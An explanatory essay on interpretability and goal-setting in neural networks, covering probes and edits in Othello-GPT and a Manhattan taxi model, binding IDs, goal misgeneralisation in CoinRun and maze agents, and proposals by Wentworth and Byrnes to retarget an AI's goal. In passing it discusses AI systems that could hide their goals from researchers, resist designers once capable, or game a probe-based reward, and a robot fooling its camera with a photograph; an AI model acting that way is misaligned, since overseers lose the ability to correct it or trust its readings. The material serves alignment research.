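Even if an AI has the same concept as people, designers have to find it among the network's millions of numbers before they can tie a goal to it. Researchers have practised mainly on board games, mazes and short texts, where they know exactly what there is to find. They can often locate an object and change what a network does by editing its representation of that object. They have had less success giving a trained network a new goal this way.

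### Reading a board inside a network

When a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from these activations. Training the probe requires many examples with known answers and does not change the network.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used probes on a network they called Othello-GPT. Othello is a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. They trained the network to continue lists of moves, and never showed it a board or the rules. After 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A copy trained without the games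 that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, did almost as well, so the network had not simply memorised games.

The probes' task was to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, with fixed weights, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

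| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Even the untrained network passes on some information about the moves, so a probe can compute part of the board state by itself. Training on random games cut the nonlinear probe's errors from about 25% to under 2%, so the network had apparently learned to compute the board state.

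The linear probes did badly because they were trained to detect the wrong concept, the colour of each disc. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, and that a linear probe can read this. A designer who wanted an agent to favour black could easily make the same mistake by tying the goal to "mine" after looking only at black's turns. The agent would then favour white on white's turns.

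### Changing the board

A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) warns that this doesn't mean the network uses it. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing the representation and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as they predicted.

Li and colleagues edited one square at a time, adjusting the network's activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the board they wanted. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on that board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12 in 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 in another 1,000 that cannot. The impossible positions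 are the harder test because they could not have appeared in the network's training data.

Editing a single layer was not enough. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc, so the researchers had to repeat the edit at every later layer. In their 2025 discussion of world models, Li and colleagues compare the activations to scratch paper that several layers write on and read from. Controlling a world model may require editing several layers, even if reading it requires only one.

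An edit should also leave everything else unchanged. For a world model that predicts many steps ahead, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* requires a single edit to cause the whole intended sequence of events. The result must also differ from what happens with no edit, a random edit or an edit aimed at the wrong target.

Changing a representation inside a network can show how much the network relies on it. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes networks that learned to solve a small puzzle cube. The researchers replaced the represented state of the cube with another that was equally far from solved but needed different moves. Networks that had explicitly learned to predict the cube's state were more likely to choose a good move for the new state. A designer might therefore be able to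 make a variable more useful for a goal by first training the network to predict it.

*MetaOthello* (2026) used the same kind of edit on networks that had learned more than one version of Othello. The probe for the classic rules was only moderately similar to the probe for one variant. It still worked about as well as that variant's own probe for editing the variant's boards, so representations that look rather different can have much the same function.

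### A map behind bad directions

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a detailed map inside a network trained to give directions around Manhattan. It was the most accurate network from the research that gave Quanta Magazine its main example of a model without a coherent map. They could recognise 99.6% of the intersections from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the taxi's represented position to put it next to its destination. At 99.3% of the intersections they could test, this edit led the network, on at least one ride, to choose the move that would reach the destination from the edited position.

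To test whether the network had learned the streets, they inserted the representation of one intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which other intersection's representation grew most. That intersection was the correct next one for 76.6% of the streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%.

They traced the bad directions to overlap between the network's representations of intersections. The network represents 4,516 intersections but packs nearly all the differences between them into 244 dimensions, so many of the representations partly coincide. Training almost never included long rides that are still far from their destination, and on these rides the signal for the taxi's position becomes weak. The representation of another intersection can then outweigh it, and the network may choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but impossible where the taxi is.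 Strengthening the correct signal removed much of the probability of illegal moves. Most mix-ups are harmless, because the intersections that overlap most tend to allow the same turns.

This is good evidence against one well-known example of a disorderly model, although a street map is much simpler than most of what people care about. It also shows that a goal could fail even if designers had bound it correctly. If the household robot represented everyone in town in this overlapping way, it might represent Smith accurately and still confuse him with his brother in an unfamiliar place.

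### Which property belongs to whom

To care for Smith when he is ill and his brother is well, a robot has to represent Smith, represent illness, and link the illness to Smith rather than to his brother. Linking properties to objects in this way is called attribute binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with short texts, such as one stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. A language model that can correctly output where Bob lives must have linked him to Thailand while processing the text, because it could not have learned this fact in training.

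Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives both members of each pair the same internal tag, called a binding ID. Alice and France get one tag, and Bob and Thailand get another. When asked about Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's tag.

They found that a tag behaves like a list of numbers that the model adds to its representation of a word. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many texts. They could then swap the tags by adding this difference to one word's activations and subtracting it from the other's. The table shows how often a model with about 30 billion parameters still gave the answer the text supported.

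| Tags swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The two countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| The two people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model attribute each country to the wrong person. Swapping both sets restored the right answers, because each person's tag again matched the right country's. Adding random numbers instead had almost no effect. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers estimate the tags from half of the names and try them on the other half. This rules out an edit that works only for particular names.

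Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large model of two families, but also found a question-answering task where the model used another method. Later work suggests that models generally combine several methods. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine models and ten tasks and found that the models relied partly on the order in which items appeared. This worked well for the first and last items but poorly for those in the middle. The models compensated with two other mechanisms, one based on the word in the question and one that points directly to the answer.

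*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) illustrates the difference with a text about items in boxes. If the jam is the second item, a model can find its box by order, as the second box, or by the box's link to the word "jam". A designer who edited only the order-based mechanism might succeed with a text about two patients but fail with a list of thirty.

Properties can also move from one object to another. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) traces how a model keeps track of objects after two boxes exchange their contents. The experiment used boxes named after letters and only one exchange. A robot that looked after Smith for years would have to update thousands of links between objects and their properties as he moved house, fell ill and recovered.

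### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The researchers chose what to look for in these experiments, but nobody chooses which of an agent's representations will influence its actions when training gives it a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that the wrong representation can influence them even if the reward is exactly what the designers intended.

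Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and during training it was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skills in the new situation but used them to pursue a different goal.

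The training examples fitted "get the coin", "run to the right" and "reach the wall" equally well, just as the factory robot's examples fitted both Ana and the current operator. To tell the last two apart, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept running to the right every time. This kind of agent has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave the highest value to being at the wall, and seeing a coin made no clear difference. Training had therefore given the two parts different substitutes for the coin.

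Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agents miss it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in it. But the designers have to know which features to separate. CoinRun generates a new level each time, so its agents had already seen plenty of variety in everything except the coin's position.

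The same can happen without any difference in position. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents got a reward for each chest they opened with a key. After training where keys were scarce, they collected far more keys than they could use when keys were plentiful.

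An agent that misses the coin might be incompetent, so researchers need to check whether it is pursuing something else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by scoring agents on the suspected substitute goal, which was never used in training. Agents that scored badly on the intended goal still scored well on the substitute, so they had kept their skills.

### Earlier goals that persist

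In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when agents learn one goal after another. They trained 108 agents to find an object in mazes, such as a red cross or a black ring, and then trained most of them to find a second object. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

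The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's preference for about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in Langosco and colleagues' test with the gem, so designers can't assume that the same feature will always matter most. Features from the first goal kept some of their value after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the shared feature became stronger and the new feature gained less.

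A simplified version of Brown and Young's explanation shows why. In this version, an agent's interest in an object is the sum of the values it gives to the object's colour and shape, and training raises both values equally until the sum reaches 1.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

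After learning about the cross, the agent already has some interest in anything red, so it needs to learn less about the ring. It ends up with an interest of 1 in the red ring and 1.25 in the red cross, although the ring was its most recent goal. In these mazes, Brown and Young's full method can predict agents' choices from their training history. They deliberately chose a simple setting, whereas a language model may go through many more stages of training on much messier goals.

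### Editing a goal inside a maze network

If training has produced the wrong goal, researchers might try to correct it by changing the network's internals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When it was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

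In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, and was more likely to do so when the cheese was close by. Three measures of distance alone predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. The network therefore seems to have had two goals, with its surroundings affecting which one it pursued.

About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of activations, called channels. Mini and colleagues saw that 11 of them were most active at the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. This changed the network's preferred move at the point of choice in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels mostly carry information about the cheese but also a little about other things.

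The researchers then raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at a location they chose. The network often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability of a correct move on the way to each square of the maze. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are averages per move, not the share of trips that succeeded. If each move on a ten-move route had a 0.695 probability of being correct, the network would get all ten right only about 3% of the time, although it could still arrive by a less direct route.

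Putting real cheese on a square attracted the network there more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers had not found. It was harder to make the network visit squares far from its usual route to the top right corner. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted from the activations the difference that cheese makes to them. This made the network less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the same difference didn't make it more likely to.

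It is debatable whether these edits changed the network's goal. Mini and colleagues describe the network as retargetable, and their edits did change where it went. But the network acted as if the cheese were in the new place, and subtracting the difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from it. This is closer to giving the network a false belief than to changing its goal. Similarly, editing where a household robot believed Smith was could send it to any room, but it would still be looking for Smith.

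*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later experiment on an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. Researchers used probes to find the agent's planned routes and then edited them. The agent followed edited routes for its own movement in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, and edited routes for boxes in 56 to 81%. With untrained probes, the average success rates were 34% or less.

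The Manhattan network has something more like a separate goal. Beckmann and colleagues found what they call a goal compass, a representation of the direction from the taxi's current position to its destination. When they fixed it to point in a chosen direction, the taxi followed that direction over 12 moves, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. The compass is therefore separate enough from the network's knowledge of the streets that researchers can change it and leave that knowledge mostly intact. But the compass can only represent a direction, so a designer could use it to send the taxi north but not to give it the goal of reaching a hospital.

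### Retargeting a search

John Wentworth has proposed going further. If researchers understood an AI's internal workings well enough, he argues, they could set its goal directly instead of hoping that training would produce the right one. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* lists the steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for whatever people want it to pursue, such as human values or what the user intends.
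2. Find the part of the AI that searches for ways to achieve a goal.
3. Connect the search to the concept, so that the concept becomes its goal.

The proposal assumes that the AI has a suitable concept, which is more likely if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that even if the concept exists, it may be very fuzzy. The proposal also assumes that training produces a general search process that can work towards many different goals. Wentworth doesn't claim to have settled what the goal should be, and expects that question to remain hard.

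Critics doubt that such a search will exist in a convenient form, because practical problem-solvers rely heavily on shortcuts that suit one goal. A chess program, for example, judges millions of positions by how likely they are to lead to a win. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, those judgements would be little help, and it would have to learn new ones. An AI given a new goal might therefore be much less capable than its competitors.

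Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. Someone looking for a route through a maze can ignore the walls and rank squares by straight-line distance from the destination, and this works for any destination. He adds that people can work out how to do almost any job. One critic doesn't expect this to make a person's brain easy to retarget. Wentworth thinks a brain could be retargeted, but that the result would be very unlike a normal person.

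A search process also generates smaller goals. For example, a robot whose main goal is to keep Smith healthy may first have to find its keys. Wentworth would therefore change only the main goal and let the search keep generating the smaller ones. Researchers would then have to distinguish the part that holds the main goal from the parts that hold temporary ones.

The maze and taxi experiments suggest that the first step is feasible for simple objects, but none of them tests the whole proposal. The compass shows that a network can represent something about its goal separately from its map, but researchers didn't have to find a general search to edit it. The proposal could also fail if an AI was already hiding its goals from researchers, so some supporters suggest inspecting it from the start of training, before it could hide them.

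### Raising the value of a concept

Steve Byrnes has a similar plan for an AI that learns as the brain does. He assumes the AI would have a world model and a separate part that gives each thought a value, and would favour plans with a high value. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, he compares the plan to making someone a fan of the moon. If the person you admire most told you the moon is wonderful, and this made a huge impression on you, you might start collecting pictures of it, volunteer for a trip there, and fiercely oppose anyone who wanted to blow it up.

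Byrnes thinks this happens because the value of a thought depends on the values of its parts. If a thought's value is the average of its parts' values, and "the moon" has a value of 10 and "a poster on the wall" has a value of 0, then the thought of a moon poster has a value of 5. Nobody has to program a separate value for moon posters.

For an AI, Byrnes would use the concept of human flourishing. Once the AI had learned the concept from human language, designers would find the activations that represent it and give them a very high value. They might set the value of everything else to zero. He hopes that the AI would then want people to flourish, much as the fan wants the moon to survive.

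Byrnes doubts whether designers would find the right activations. They might play videos to the AI and note what becomes active when someone says "human flourishing". But those activations might represent a person saying the words, or a person saying them in a video. An AI that valued them could fill the world with recordings of the phrase. Byrnes suggests studying when the activations occur and what they connect to. For example, designers could use scenes in which the two meanings come apart:

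| Scene | If the activations represent flourishing | If they represent talk of it |
|---|---|---|
| A narrator uses the phrase over pictures of a thriving village | Active | Active |
| A silent film of the same village | Active | Inactive |
| A dictator uses the phrase in a ruined city | Inactive | Active |

Only the last two scenes help tell the meanings apart, and even they wouldn't show whether the AI distinguished a real village from a filmed one. Byrnes considers that distinction especially important, and thinks the AI might need some training in a robot body to learn it.

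He prefers the concept of flourishing to one such as "I am being helpful" because designers can show an AI examples of people flourishing. To find the activations for sincere helpfulness, they would have to identify times when the AI was being sincerely helpful, and it might behave the same way if it were only pretending.

Byrnes doesn't expect the AI to deceive itself into believing that everyone is flourishing, because it would judge a plan to do so by its present values, as Hibbard's agent does. One reader objected that this helps only if the AI's concept is already accurate. In the reader's example, someone who thinks the moon is a white circle will be satisfied with a paper moon, and may resist learning what the moon really is because a paper one is easier to protect.

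The concept could also split into parts after designers had set its value, as the concept of death did when surgeons learned to stop hearts. The AI would then have to decide which parts it cared about, and Byrnes says designers would have no control over the result. For instance, it might object to people changing themselves with technology because the changed people didn't fit its idea of a human.

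The AI would also develop other values. If it valued only flourishing, it might forget to charge its battery, so it would probably need to learn to value useful habits. Byrnes expects the AI to value these habits less than flourishing, but he admits that it might one day decide it cared more about them. The timing is also difficult, because designers would have to act after the AI had learned the concept of flourishing but before it could resist them. Byrnes says the plan was the least bad one he knew, but that he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

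### Goals that robots receive as pictures

Some robots already pursue goals in a learned latent space, which is the set of all the internal states a world model can represent. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from videos to predict how a scene will develop in terms of its own internal representation instead of predicting every pixel. Researchers then trained a version on recordings of robot arms, so that it could also predict the effects of an arm's movements. To tell the robot what to do, they give it a picture of the result they want. It then does the following:

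1. It converts the goal picture and the current camera image into lists of numbers.
2. It predicts which list each of many possible sequences of movements would lead to.
3. It chooses the sequence whose predicted list is closest to the goal's.
4. It makes the first movement, looks again and repeats the process.

The model converts the goal picture into a list of numbers, which serves as the target, so nobody has to find the part of the model that represents a cup. But the picture doesn't indicate which of its features matter. Suppose the list has only two numbers, one for the cup's position and one for the room's brightness. If the goal picture shows a cup on a shelf in a bright room, the robot adds up the differences in position and brightness between that picture and what it currently sees.

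| | Cup's position | Brightness | Difference from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal picture | 1.0 | 0.9 | |
| Put the cup on the shelf | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Leave the cup and turn on the lamp | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The robot turns on the lamp. Designers could give the cup's position more weight, but in a real model they would first have to find the number that represents it. A goal picture also doesn't show whether the robot should move this particular cup or any similar one. In principle, the robot could satisfy the goal by holding a photograph of the shelf in front of the camera.

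The plan also depends on the model correctly representing what the robot's movements cause. *Do-JEPA* (2026) points out that such models learn to predict what happened next in recorded data, whereas planning requires predicting what would happen if the robot acted differently. For example, if the arm in every recording moves just as a conveyor belt starts, a model could treat the arm as the cause of the boxes' motion and still predict the recordings perfectly. In one of the paper's artificial tests, the model with the smallest prediction error did not represent which part of the scene an action affects, and another model assigned the effect of every action to an irrelevant part.

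One newer design represents each object separately and trains the model to infer a hidden object from the others. This might make it easier to attach a goal to a particular object. But *Do-JEPA* notes that hiding an object changes only the model's input, not what happens in the world. The paper instead uses a simulator to run the same scene twice, once with an action and once without it. Everything else is identical, so any difference between the two futures must be due to the action. Designers can't rerun the real world this way, so a household robot would depend on how well the simulator matched the house.

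### Rewards from internal readings

Designers can also use a probe's reading as a reward. For example, they could train a probe to estimate Smith's health from a robot's world model and reward the robot whenever the estimate was high. The goal would then depend on the robot's conclusions about Smith rather than directly on a thermometer, much as Hibbard intended. But a probe that is accurate in ordinary use may become inaccurate once an agent is trying to raise its reading.

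Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans, 10 of which would make Smith healthy. The probe gives high readings to all 10, but also to 10 of the 990 bad plans. It is right about 99% of the plans, yet a planner that chose at random among those with high readings would choose a bad one half the time. The planner would do even worse if it chose the plan with the highest reading and the probe's worst mistakes produced the highest readings. Considering more plans would give it more chances to find such a mistake.

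In a small example from the Othello experiment, Li and colleagues changed the probe's reading as intended by adjusting the activations at one layer. But when the next layer restored the original disc, the first layer's reading did not match the board represented in the rest of the network. An agent trained to produce a high reading might likewise learn to produce it at one layer while its other layers represented Smith as ill.

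Training creates this danger because it can change both the agent's behaviour and the network that the probe reads. Designers can reduce it by keeping the world model fixed while the agent learns to act, although the agent may still find situations that the probe misreads. They can also retrain the probe on new examples and compare it with a second probe that is not used in the reward. Growing disagreement between the two is a sign of a problem. The second probe helps less if both were trained on the same mistaken labels, such as those the nurse took from Smith's medical record.
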